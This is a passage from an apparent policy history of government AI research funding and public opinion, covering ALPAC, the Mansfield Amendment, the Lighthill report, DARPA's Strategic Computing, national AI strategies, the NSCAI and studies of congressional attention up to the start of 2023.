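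Legislators left the restrictions of the 1990s in place but exempted a new group of plants from most of them, so they did not have to persuade Europeans to accept the older GM crops. Supporters promised plants that would resist drought and pests and need fewer pesticides, which gave politicians a better argument than the early weedkiller-resistant crops had. Much of the dispute was about patents, according to IP Helpdesk's *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026). Patents matter a great deal to seed companies and plant breeders but are unlikely to lead many consumers to protest.

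## AI research funding before 2010: decisions made without public attention

AI before 2010 consisted largely of university research and military projects, so unlike nuclear power and GM crops, it gave most people nothing to close down or refuse to buy. Governments paid for much of that work, and several times they abruptly raised, cut or redirected the money. The records of who decided what, and why, support only part of the account often given in histories of AI, in which repeated booms were followed by "AI winters" when disappointed sponsors withdrew.

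### A field with few sponsors

The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500 towards the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. The US armed services soon became the main sponsors, and in 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) set up a computing office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the agency provided most of the country's support for AI from the 1960s to the 1990s. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it paid for a computing project that spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

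The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No "First AI Winter"*, published in Communications of the ACM, that ARPA gave money to well-connected groups, mainly at MIT and Stanford, without formal competitive review and without asking for specific results. Licklider had taught at MIT before he began sending it government money, and he later returned there.

Newspaper readers would have learned little about these decisions. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched the New York Times's summaries of its articles from 1956 to 1986. They found 40 that mentioned AI, the earliest from 1977, after the best-known funding decisions of the 1960s and early 1970s. Reporters sometimes used other terms, such as "electronic brain", and 247 summaries mentioned robots, though in the 1950s "robot" often meant a missile.

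### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

By the early 1960s the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had spent about a decade funding attempts to translate Russian by computer. In October 1963 Leland Haworth, the director of the NSF, asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee to advise all three agencies. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

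In ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee judged machine translation mainly as a service the government might buy. It found no shortage of human translators. About 500 had registered for work with the federal employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The Air Force's system, whose output people had to correct, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. In a test on physics texts, comprehension was 29 per cent lower among readers of uncorrected machine translations than among readers of human ones. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

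The ALPAC report put past government spending on machine translation at $20 million. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks American research received closer to $12–13 million, because the total included conferences, work abroad and probably a good deal of computer equipment. He says the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years, but warns against exaggerating its effect. The Georgetown University project, whose system ALPAC criticised, had received no funding since 1963. Projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had also ended before the report came out, but one at the University of Texas lasted until 1975.

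The committee wanted the government to keep funding basic research on language and computers. Some of the Academy's advisers feared readers would miss this. In July 1966 Harvey Brooks, who chaired its committee on science and public policy, passed on Pierce's estimate that such research should receive $2.5–3 million a year.

Officials and experts made the decision without the public, but it shaped public opinion. Hutchins adds that the report convinced the general public and other scientists that machine translation had failed.

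### Vietnam and the Mansfield Amendment

Public anger did affect AI funding a few years later, although the anger was about the Vietnam War. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opposed the war and wanted civilian agencies to pay for more of the country's science. In late 1969 Congress adopted his amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment barred the Pentagon from spending that year's money on any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The National Research Council links its passage to growing public concern about the "military-industrial complex" and the military's dominance of academic science.

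According to Haigh, opponents of the Vietnam War forced the staff of Marvin Minsky's AI laboratory at MIT to work behind locked doors and barricades. The protesters objected to military money on campus and would probably have had little objection to the same programs under a civilian sponsor.

Congress's auditors examined the results in GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a June 1970 report to Mansfield. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, had ordered the services and agencies to end every project that failed the test, but nobody at the Pentagon defined what the test meant. The Army, Navy and Air Force reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. Of these, 220 were due to receive a total of $8.8 million that year, about 2 per cent of the available research funds. The Navy gave up a 14-year study of tooth decay, and the Air Force dropped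 26 of its 27 projects in nuclear physics.

ARPA, the main sponsor of AI, did not disqualify any of its projects under the amendment. GAO thought the agency had read the amendment more broadly than the military services had, and questioned several projects, including one for nearly $9.6 million to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists. ARPA's director, Eberhardt Rechtin, told Congress that the amendment had changed little. He and his deputy had reviewed all the agency's research in late 1967 and early 1968 and shifted it further towards defence. The amendment mainly required them to write down each project's military purpose.

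AI researchers did notice a change. Lawrence Roberts took over ARPA's computing office in 1969 and gave AI its own budget line, so officials had to justify it separately to the Pentagon and Congress. The National Research Council found that the money going to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University "did not cease or even diminish much". But ARPA began to ask for interim reports and more tangible results.

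One programme funded in the new style was for speech recognition. In 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to a computer system that could understand continuous speech. He had wanted it to handle 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room. A system from Carnegie Mellon came close to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had agreed on the details of the tests in advance, and some DARPA managers thought the programme had failed. The agency ended it without funding the five-year continuation Roberts had planned. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the programme at Carnegie Mellon, later founded Dragon Systems, which sold some of the first successful dictation software.

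Anger about the war therefore seems to have helped redirect AI research without greatly reducing it. The protesters wanted less military influence over universities, but AI researchers who stayed with ARPA now had to show that their work was more useful to the military than before.

It is hard to say how much of this the amendment caused. Rechtin's review came almost two years earlier, and Roberts might have wanted a separate AI budget anyway. Congress also relaxed the strict wording after a year and accepted a "potential relationship" to a military function. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, later wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master". Some of the redirection may have happened only on paper, since ARPA staff wrote the statements of relevance with help from some of the contractors who wanted the money.

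### The Lighthill report and the first "AI winter"

In Britain, Brian Flowers, the head of the Science Research Council, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. The council was the main source of money for university science and wanted help deciding on requests to fund AI, according to *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* by John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory and was one of the main critics of Lighthill's report. In *Lighthill Report* (1972), Lighthill described himself as a lay person who had spent two months looking through the literature. He approved of work on industrial automation and computer studies of the brain, but opposed funding attempts to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence.

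According to the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025), the council was worried about costs and had strongly indicated to Lighthill what it expected. Haigh says the report was meant to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's leading centre for AI. Both accounts draw on Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), which also attributes the report's conclusions to Lighthill's lifelong belief that good research stays close to practical problems. If so, the council may have chosen a reviewer who already believed what it wanted him to conclude.

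The public could follow the argument only after the council had received Lighthill's advice. Lighthill had finished his survey by July 1972, and the council published it the next year with replies from Michie and others. In 1973 the BBC also filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London, in which Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory argued with Lighthill about whether general-purpose robots were possible. There is little sign that viewers' reactions influenced the council.

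Many later writers treat the Lighthill report as the start of an international collapse. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) dates the first winter to the mid-1970s, after Lighthill's report and other criticism. *Learning to Play* (2026) states that funding for AI research "all but dried up". *NLP Meets the World* (2025) repeats a claim that Lighthill's conclusions were the rationale for American funding cuts in the 1970s.

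The American records do not fit this account well. ARPA had begun asking for military relevance by early 1968, more than four years before Lighthill wrote. Even Haigh, who doubts there was a first AI winter, dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973, the year the Lighthill report came out, but GAO had already audited the restriction in 1970.

Haigh notes that AI was also gaining researchers. The AI special interest group of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, when the AI winter was supposedly at its worst. Membership does not measure funding, however, and a growing field can still have less money per person. Haigh accepts that the few famous laboratories may have suffered while smaller groups multiplied. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, pressed those laboratories harder for results the military could use. Their staff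 and graduates also wrote many of the memoirs, which may be why the laboratories' difficulties came to be treated as the history of the whole field.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project and its rivals

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language, which eventually cost about $400 million. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He called for heavy public spending on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Haigh calls this campaign "hugely successful" in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. Feigenbaum had helped to invent expert systems and co-founded three companies, so he had a personal stake in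 the outcome.

DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002) reports that the programme spent an extra $1 billion on computer research from 1983 to 1993 to achieve machine intelligence. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, conceived it partly to fund his own research community. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, sold it by linking it to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japan. Many of the programme's veterans said instead that it began because advances in chips and computer design had made thinking machines feasible. Roland and Shiman take both explanations seriously. DARPA commissioned their history but then withdrew its support, and they never got full access to its files.

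Britain also reversed course. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom recommended a national computing programme in 1982, and Margaret Thatcher's government started it the next year. It was to cost £350 million over five years, with £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. The programme's AI research was called "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which avoided a term that Lighthill had helped to discredit. British voters had not asked for AI research to stop in 1973 or to resume in 1983.

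Public opinion may have helped AI funding indirectly. Haigh notes that politicians were trying to benefit from a widespread belief that microcomputers were about to transform the economy. Many Americans also feared Japanese competition, whatever they thought about expert systems. Officials could appeal to both to defend programmes whose contents few voters knew.

### The cuts of the late 1980s

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, warned colleagues in 1984 that expectations had risen too high. In his worst case, Strategic Computing would collapse because its self-driving vehicles did not work, Japan's government would give up, every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists thought might follow a nuclear war.

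Cooper, who had won support for the programme, left DARPA in July 1985, and Kahn, who had conceived it, left that September. In November 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician sceptical of AI, took over the computing office, and at the end of that year the agency abandoned its autonomous land vehicle. Haigh also blames the programme's decline on federal budget cuts and disappointing results from most of its projects other than speech recognition. DARPA then moved its computing money towards faster machines for numerical problems.

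Companies were losing interest too. Expert systems were meant to replace scarce experts, but they turned out to need specialists to maintain them. The computer maker DEC said that two of its expert systems saved more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining such systems. Few other firms could afford that, and the market collapsed.

The documented causes of this second winter are therefore stronger than those of the first, but AI research did not stop. DARPA kept paying for speech recognition into the late 1990s, and South Korea increased its AI funding while the United States was cutting back. Researchers also kept developing neural networks, which learn from examples, under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", so counting only projects labelled AI overstates the fall.

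### What the newspapers can show

Fast and Horvitz offer the longest measure of attention to AI. They collected more than 3 million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, judged whether it was about AI, rated it on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked any hopes and concerns it expressed. The researchers then calculated what share of each year's articles discussed AI.

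Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The share of articles that mentioned AI fell from the late 1980s, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009, several years before governments began to publish national AI strategies. Worry that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988. Set beside the funding decisions, the coverage looks like this:

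| Years | Funding decisions | New York Times coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1973 | ALPAC, Mansfield Amendment, Lighthill | No article summary mentions AI |
| 1982–1983 | Fifth Generation, Strategic Computing and Alvey begin | Interest is growing from a very low level |
| 1987–1989 | DARPA abandons its vehicle and turns away from Strategic Computing | AI's share of articles falls, and worry about slow progress peaks |
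| 1990–1995 | Strategic Computing ends, and DARPA still funds speech recognition | AI's share falls to its lowest point |

A hostile press probably did not drive the cuts, since most articles that took a side were optimistic. It is harder to tell whether falling attention contributed. The yearly figures cannot show whether coverage or funding fell first. A 1988 article that the workers marked as being about slow progress reported that the AI industry was already cutting back, which suggests that journalists were describing a slump after it began. Disappointing products could also have driven away reporters and sponsors independently. If researchers stopped calling their work AI, both coverage and funding would appear to fall more than they did.

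The data have other weaknesses. One newspaper is a poor stand-in for the public, and the workers agreed on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic only 70 per cent of the time. Fast and Horvitz checked one of their trends against Reddit posts, but only for 2010 to 2015. For the years before 1986 they had summaries instead of full articles, so nobody can compare the two periods directly.

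The comparison suggests that officials had almost no reason to fear voters when they made these decisions, because AI received so little coverage. But coverage was low both when officials increased funding and when they cut it, so public indifference cannot explain why they did one rather than the other.

### Exposed to officials, sheltered from opponents

Public indifference could still have made AI easier to cut by leaving it with few supporters outside government. Kahn and Cooper's programme did not last long in its original form after they left, and the Edinburgh laboratory depended on a council that wanted to save money. AI had no equivalent of the patients' groups that persuaded Congress to spend more on their diseases. If thousands of people had written to their representatives in 1988 to defend research on expert systems, DARPA might have been more cautious about cutting it.

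Haigh gives other reasons for the dependence on a few sponsors: a handful of laboratories did most of the early work, they needed expensive computers, and for decades they produced little that companies wanted to buy. More public interest would not have changed the first two. Dependence on a few officials could also protect AI, as it did in 1970, when ARPA's leaders kept every project while the Air Force stopped funding nuclear physics.

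The 1980s also count against the argument. AI had more public attention than before and more sponsors, including private companies and several governments, yet it suffered a worse slump. Nearly all the sponsors had backed the same technology, so they lost confidence at about the same time. The greater attention may even have worsened the slump by raising expectations.

There is better evidence that public indifference protected AI from opposition. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA experiments but does not seem to have held a hearing on MIT's AI laboratory, also in the city. In 1983, a year after a huge demonstration in New York for a nuclear freeze, DARPA announced a programme to build intelligent machines for war. The programme's most organised critics were a small group of computer scientists.

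AI may also have escaped opposition because it had done people so little harm. The New York Times did not publish a summary about AI taking people's jobs until the early 1980s. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of people losing control of AI in the thirty years that followed. Recombinant DNA had not harmed anyone by 1976 either, but scientists themselves had warned that it might, and Cambridge residents could picture a germ escaping from a building down the street. Few AI researchers gave the public a comparable warning.

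## The rise of AI on government agendas, 2010 to 2022

In the 1980s a handful of agencies decided how much governments spent on AI. By the end of the 2010s presidents and prime ministers were announcing AI strategies themselves. Most voters had still given AI little thought, so something other than public demand must have put it on government agendas.

### A pessimistic inquiry in 2013

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, tried to work out how well governments would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. It asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, to examine how policy-makers had dealt with comparable threats. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features that would make a past threat comparable to AGI: it arrived at an unpredictable time,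 the world had little experience of it, a good outcome required global coordination, a good outcome required careful work in advance, policy-makers had strong personal reasons to solve the problem, and the stakes were global.

Most of the cases were poor matches. Climate change mainly threatened people in poor countries, not the officials making the decisions. Solar storms would cost at most $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion. The financial crisis was a closer match. It hurt most businesses and many powerful people, yet officials had ignored warnings about excessive borrowing, and no particular agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick thought this gave a small but significant reason to doubt that policy-makers would deal with AI successfully.

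The inquiry rested on little evidence. Sinick's view of the financial crisis came from a single book. He looked only briefly at the Cuban missile crisis and at the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, where governments may have acted surprisingly fast. MIRI said it could not yet draw confident conclusions, and it left recombinant DNA and nuclear proliferation for later. None of its six features mentions voters. MIRI seems to have assumed that officials' fear of disaster would matter more than elections, which was reasonable when hardly anyone outside a few research groups was thinking about AGI.

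### Deep learning, AlphaGo and the first national strategies

Governments took up AI within a few years of a technical advance in 2012, but mostly for its economic and military promise. That year, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in an annual contest to identify objects in photographs. Its five best guesses left out the right answer for about 15 per cent of the images, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Technology companies rushed to hire people who understood the method, called deep learning. Google bought the Toronto group's start-up in 2013 and the London company DeepMind in 2014.

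In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one in Seoul. Many millions of people watched, most of them in East Asia. Two days after the last game, South Korea's government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, about $860 million, on AI over five years. The match looks like a clear example of a focusing event, but officials had already been planning an AI institute, so the match may only have brought the announcement forward.

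In the United States, Barack Obama's administration held public workshops on AI in 2016 and published three reports between October and December. It reported that the federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and recommended spending more. In one report, it judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. Neither main candidate in that year's presidential election made an issue of AI.

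Canada adopted the first national AI strategy in March 2017, with C$125 million for research. In 2018 France promised €1.5 billion by 2022 and Germany promised €3 billion by 2025. Dozens of other countries produced strategies, though relatively few had adopted formal regulation by the early 2020s (Daniel Schiff, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, 2023). So many governments acted within two or three years of one another that public opinion in each country is an unlikely explanation. Ministers were looking at the same technical results and at what other governments were doing.

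### China and the absence of elections

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and the authorities stopped Chinese media from showing the match live. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan's target for that year was a core AI industry with a yearly output of 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion. Researchers at Georgetown University later estimated that the Chinese government had spent only a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, although people often quote output targets like this one as if they were budgets.

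Chinese leaders cannot be voted out, so their decisions give some idea of how a government acts without electoral pressure. The absence of elections seems to have made little difference to research funding. China set bolder targets than Canada or France, but all three made AI a priority at about the same time. Voters in the democracies did not object, which left their leaders about as free as China's. International rivalry and the progress of the technology may be enough to explain the spending in both China and the democracies.

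In March 2022 China also began to enforce some of the first binding AI rules anywhere, which covered algorithms that recommend videos, set prices and assign work. Companies had to let users switch off personalised recommendations, and delivery platforms had to protect their workers' pay and rest. The delivery rules followed an outcry in 2020, when a Chinese magazine described how riders broke traffic laws to meet deadlines set by software. The leadership responded to some public complaints even though it had no election to fear, perhaps because it worried about unrest.

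But the Chinese government chose which complaints to answer. The same rules required companies to promote official values and to register any algorithm that could sway public opinion, and the police kept using facial recognition widely. Censorship also makes it hard to know what Chinese people wanted or how much they cared, so the comparison with democracies can only be loose.

### The National Security Commission and its $32 billion target

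Fear of China gave American supporters of AI spending their best argument. In 2018 Congress used a defence bill to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the 15 commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* reported that other members came from Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, and that none represented a privacy or civil rights group. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, one of the commissioners, had helped write the study of the New York Times's coverage of AI.

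The commission resembles the committee of experts and managers that Culpepper expects governments to rely on when voters are not watching. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included draft text for laws. In NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Final Report*, the executive director wrote that members of Congress and their staff "worked closely with us". Several of the commission's proposals entered the annual defence bill before the commission finished its work, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress*.

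The commission was much less successful in getting money. NSCAI's *Winning the Technology Competition*, part of the commission's 750-page final report of March 2021, called for spending on non-defence AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (Peterson, 2021) reported that the commission also wanted the Pentagon's annual AI research budget to rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion. The commissioners evidently saw public indifference as an obstacle, since they complained in a draft quoted by Defense Daily that Americans had "not contemplated the scale of public resources required".

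The figures for non-defence research in 2020 and 2021 come from AIwire (2020), and those for 2025 come from *Innovation Lightbulb*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

| Fiscal year | Figure for non-defence AI research | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | White House request | $0.97 billion |
| 2020 | Estimate of what Congress provided | $1.12 billion |
| 2021 | White House request | $1.50 billion |
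| 2025 | Commission's target | $16 billion |
| 2025 | Actual spending | about $3.3 billion |

In 2020 Congress gave AI about 15 per cent more money than President Donald Trump had asked for, without any sign that voters wanted it to. Spending then roughly tripled in five years, though some of the increase may reflect agencies counting more of their work as AI. Even after that growth, spending was only about a fifth of the commission's target.

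Indifference may help explain both results. Nobody campaigned against more money for AI, so Congress could easily increase funding. But finding $16 billion for it would not have won any legislator many votes. The shortfall has other good explanations. Few budgets double five years running, and American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, which made public money look less necessary. CSIS disputes that inference, arguing that public research produces early ideas that companies then develop.

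### The laws of 2020 and 2022

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the main American law on AI research in this period, attracted almost no attention of its own. Supporters put it inside the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill for reasons unrelated to AI, including that it left social media companies' legal protection in place, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. Supporters of an issue that voters ignore can still get it to a vote by attaching it to a bill that Congress passes every year.

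According to Peterson, the National Science Foundation (NSF) would spend $868 million on AI in 2021 under the act, rising to $1.06 billion in 2025, and the Department of Energy would go from $200 million to $262 million. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, would reach $93 million by 2025. Part of NIST's work concerned the safety and trustworthiness of AI systems, so the act included a little money for AI safety. The act placed no obligations on companies that developed AI.

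These sums were upper limits and statements of intent. When the House first considered a similar bill, *House SS&T Committee Introduces Bipartisan AI Research Bill* (2020), published by CRA, an association of computing researchers, explained that such a law allows but does not require Congress's budget committees to spend money. For AI, however, Congress was already spending close to the planned amounts.

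The gap between the money Congress authorised and the money it provided was much larger under the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The law gave the semiconductor industry about $52 billion and authorised about $81 billion for the NSF over five years, with AI among the favoured fields. The law itself provided the chip makers' money, but the NSF's depended on later budgets. In 2024 Congress gave the agency about $9 billion of the nearly $16 billion authorised. Chip makers were better organised than scientists, and voters had noticed when a recent chip shortage stopped car factories and pushed up prices.

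### What Americans wanted in 2018

In a 2017 poll, nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with AI. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for a research centre at Oxford (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Eighty-two per cent agreed that AI, robots or both needed careful management, and 6 per cent disagreed. Forty-one per cent supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it. People were less keen on machines that could do almost every job better than a typical human. Thirty-four per cent thought such machines would do more harm than good, and 26 per cent expected them to do more good. The first group included the 12 per cent of respondents who thought the result could be as bad as human extinction.

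The survey also found that people considered harm from AI among the less likely and less damaging of 15 global risks. Each respondent rated five of the risks for their likelihood within ten years and for the damage they would do. Respondents considered weapons of mass destruction the most damaging, and natural disasters, cyberattacks and extreme weather the most likely. The ratings are useful only for comparing risks, because taken literally they imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within a decade.

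When the researchers instead asked about 13 problems that AI might cause, such as loss of privacy or biased hiring, respondents on average rated each at least somewhat important for governments and companies to manage. People tend to say this about any problem pollsters ask about. The question does not measure salience, because respondents could call one problem important without giving up anything else.

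It is also hard to tell what policy the 82 per cent wanted, because "careful management" does not name a law or an agency. Only 26 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI, compared with 41 per cent for technology companies. Many respondents may not have been thinking of the products that regulators would deal with, since most of those asked assumed that Google Search and Google Translate did not use AI. On relations with China, respondents leaned towards both investing more in military AI and cooperating to avoid an arms race.

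Zhang and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that public opinion "has not shaped much of these conversations" among technologists and policy-makers. They expected it to become more influential, as it had on immigration and trade.

### Whether Congress followed the public on Twitter

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff 2024) tested whether the public was influencing Congress even then. It used 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. Members posted about 1.1 million tweets in those years, so roughly one in 750 was about AI. More than half of the members who used Twitter never mentioned AI there.

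He then used lists of words to sort the tweets by theme. Tweets containing "growth" or "invest" went under innovation, those containing "privacy" or "bias" under ethics, and those containing "China" or "arms race" under competition. A tweet could belong to more than one theme.

Interest in AI was rising everywhere, and any two rising series will look related even if neither affects the other. Most models in Schiff's main method therefore compare changes from one week to the next. The method also accounts for the tendency of busy weeks to follow one another. He used it to test whether Congress tweeted more about AI in the weeks when the public did. He reported the result as the number of extra tweets from Congress when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the weekly figures usually vary.

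| Theme | Extra tweets from Congress that week | Increase over the usual level | Probability of so strong a link by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 73.3% |

The links for AI in general and for innovation are statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but those for ethics and competition are not. The 22.4 per cent increase amounts to only one or two more tweets a week from the whole of Congress, depending on the baseline. Schiff used a baseline of 6.66 tweets a week, but 1,477 tweets over three years average more than nine a week.

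Schiff thinks influence ran mainly from the public to Congress, partly because a rise of the same size in Congress's tweeting went with only 2.4 per cent more tweeting by the public. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures describe activity in the same week and are about equally unlikely to be due to chance. They could reflect a single association that looks larger for Congress because its few tweets vary more around their average. A news story that prompted both groups to tweet at once would produce the same pattern.

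His other method, the vector autoregression that Barberá and colleagues had used, is better for finding out who moved first because it uses data from the previous two weeks. Earlier public tweeting accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress accounted for almost none of the variation in the public's. This supports Schiff's interpretation. But when he limited the simpler method to public tweets from one to three weeks earlier, the link with Congress weakened and was no longer significant.

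The lack of an effect for ethics may be partly due to a shortage of data, since only about 5 per cent of the public's tweets dealt with it. Yet ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while its share of the public's tweets rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Most of Congress's interest must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from researchers, campaign groups or the press.

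People who put #AI in a tweet are also a poor sample of the public. Schiff expected them to be younger, more educated and more often male than other Americans. A hashtag search also finds companies advertising their products, which might explain why innovation was so popular. At best, the study describes the "public" as Schiff defined it, people with an unusual interest in AI. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), which describes a later study by New York University researchers, reports that politically engaged partisans influence state legislators more than other constituents do.

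Schiff's data record tweets rather than policy decisions. They cover the months in which Congress created the National Security Commission, but they cannot show whether the hashtag contributed to that decision, and nobody has found evidence that it did.

### How stories and expert advice reached state legislators

If ordinary voters seldom raise AI with legislators, other people can do so fairly easily. In late 2021 Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, while others offered a fact sheet. A comparison group received only basic information about the think tank.

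Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, found that stories raised legislators' engagement by 34 per cent over the comparison group and that expert information raised it by 28 per cent. They treated the two as equally effective. They also found that messages about ethics did as well as messages about the economy and competition, whatever the legislator's party. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to respond.

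Because the emails were randomly assigned, this experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Twitter study. It suggests that politicians paid some attention to ethical concerns when someone raised them. But "engagement" meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending an online seminar. A click takes little effort and may come from an assistant, and the experiment did not track how politicians voted.

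State legislators were starting to vote on AI by then. One study found 181 AI-related bills in the states up to 2022, according to the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, an interview with one of the study's researchers. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) observed in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early American policymaking on AI appeared bipartisan. Parties have less reason to take opposite sides on an issue when few of their voters care about it.

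### Ethical concerns in federal documents

Schiff studied what federal officials did with ethical concerns about AI once they had heard them. He read 63 strategies, reports and other papers on AI that the government had published or endorsed between 2016 and 2020, about 2,300 pages in all, and labelled each relevant paragraph by the problems and remedies it mentioned. Fifty-seven of the documents discussed ethics and 59 discussed innovation, but innovation was the dominant theme in 40 and ethics in 12.

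Ethics tended to appear in introductions and statements of principle, and was less prominent in the proposed actions. More than half of the remedies fell into four groups: cooperation between government and industry, research and adoption of AI, access to data, and training for workers. Schiff suggests that officials adopted ethical aims when a technical fix seemed available, as with privacy, and avoided those that would require larger social changes, such as reducing inequality. However, some of the strongest statements on ethics came from the armed forces and the intelligence agencies.

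The public had a small part in these plans. Forty-six documents mentioned it, but only 13 treated public opinion as something to consider, and few cited a poll. Officials mostly wrote about educating people and winning their trust so that they would use AI. The Department of Commerce worried that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". So public opinion may have had some influence even when few people were paying attention, because officials could imagine a future backlash like the one against GM crops. That worry probably led agencies to offer more reassurance, since they had a reason to promise trustworthy AI but were under no pressure to define it.

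Schiff labelled all the paragraphs himself, and another reader might have sorted some differently. His documents also come mainly from the executive branch and leave out Congress and lobbyists. His dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff 2022), combines the documents, the tweets and the email experiment, and concludes that the American AI agenda "remains primarily expert-driven".

### Rules without public pressure in Europe

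The European Union shows that experts do not always choose research money over rules. European opinion was similar to American opinion. In a 2017 survey, 88 per cent of EU residents agreed that robots and AI required careful management, and fewer than half had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the past year. Yet Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on AI in July 2019, while seeking the presidency of the European Commission, and the Commission proposed an AI Act in April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and imposed requirements on others it classified as high-risk, such as software for hiring workers.

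Low salience alone therefore cannot explain why the United States had no comparable law. The EU had long regulated products across its market, had recently adopted strict rules on personal data, and had few large AI companies of its own to object. National governments agreed on their common position on the act on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

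## Public money for AI safety since 2023

ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release on 30 November 2022, and many people who had never thought about AI could try it. Within a year Britain and the United States had each announced a public institute to test AI models for dangers. British ministers promised their money before much of the public alarm about AI, and at first wanted it for something else. In the United States, that alarm led to very little funding.

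### From ChatGPT to the Bletchley summit

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 13 March 2023 | Britain announces a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT |
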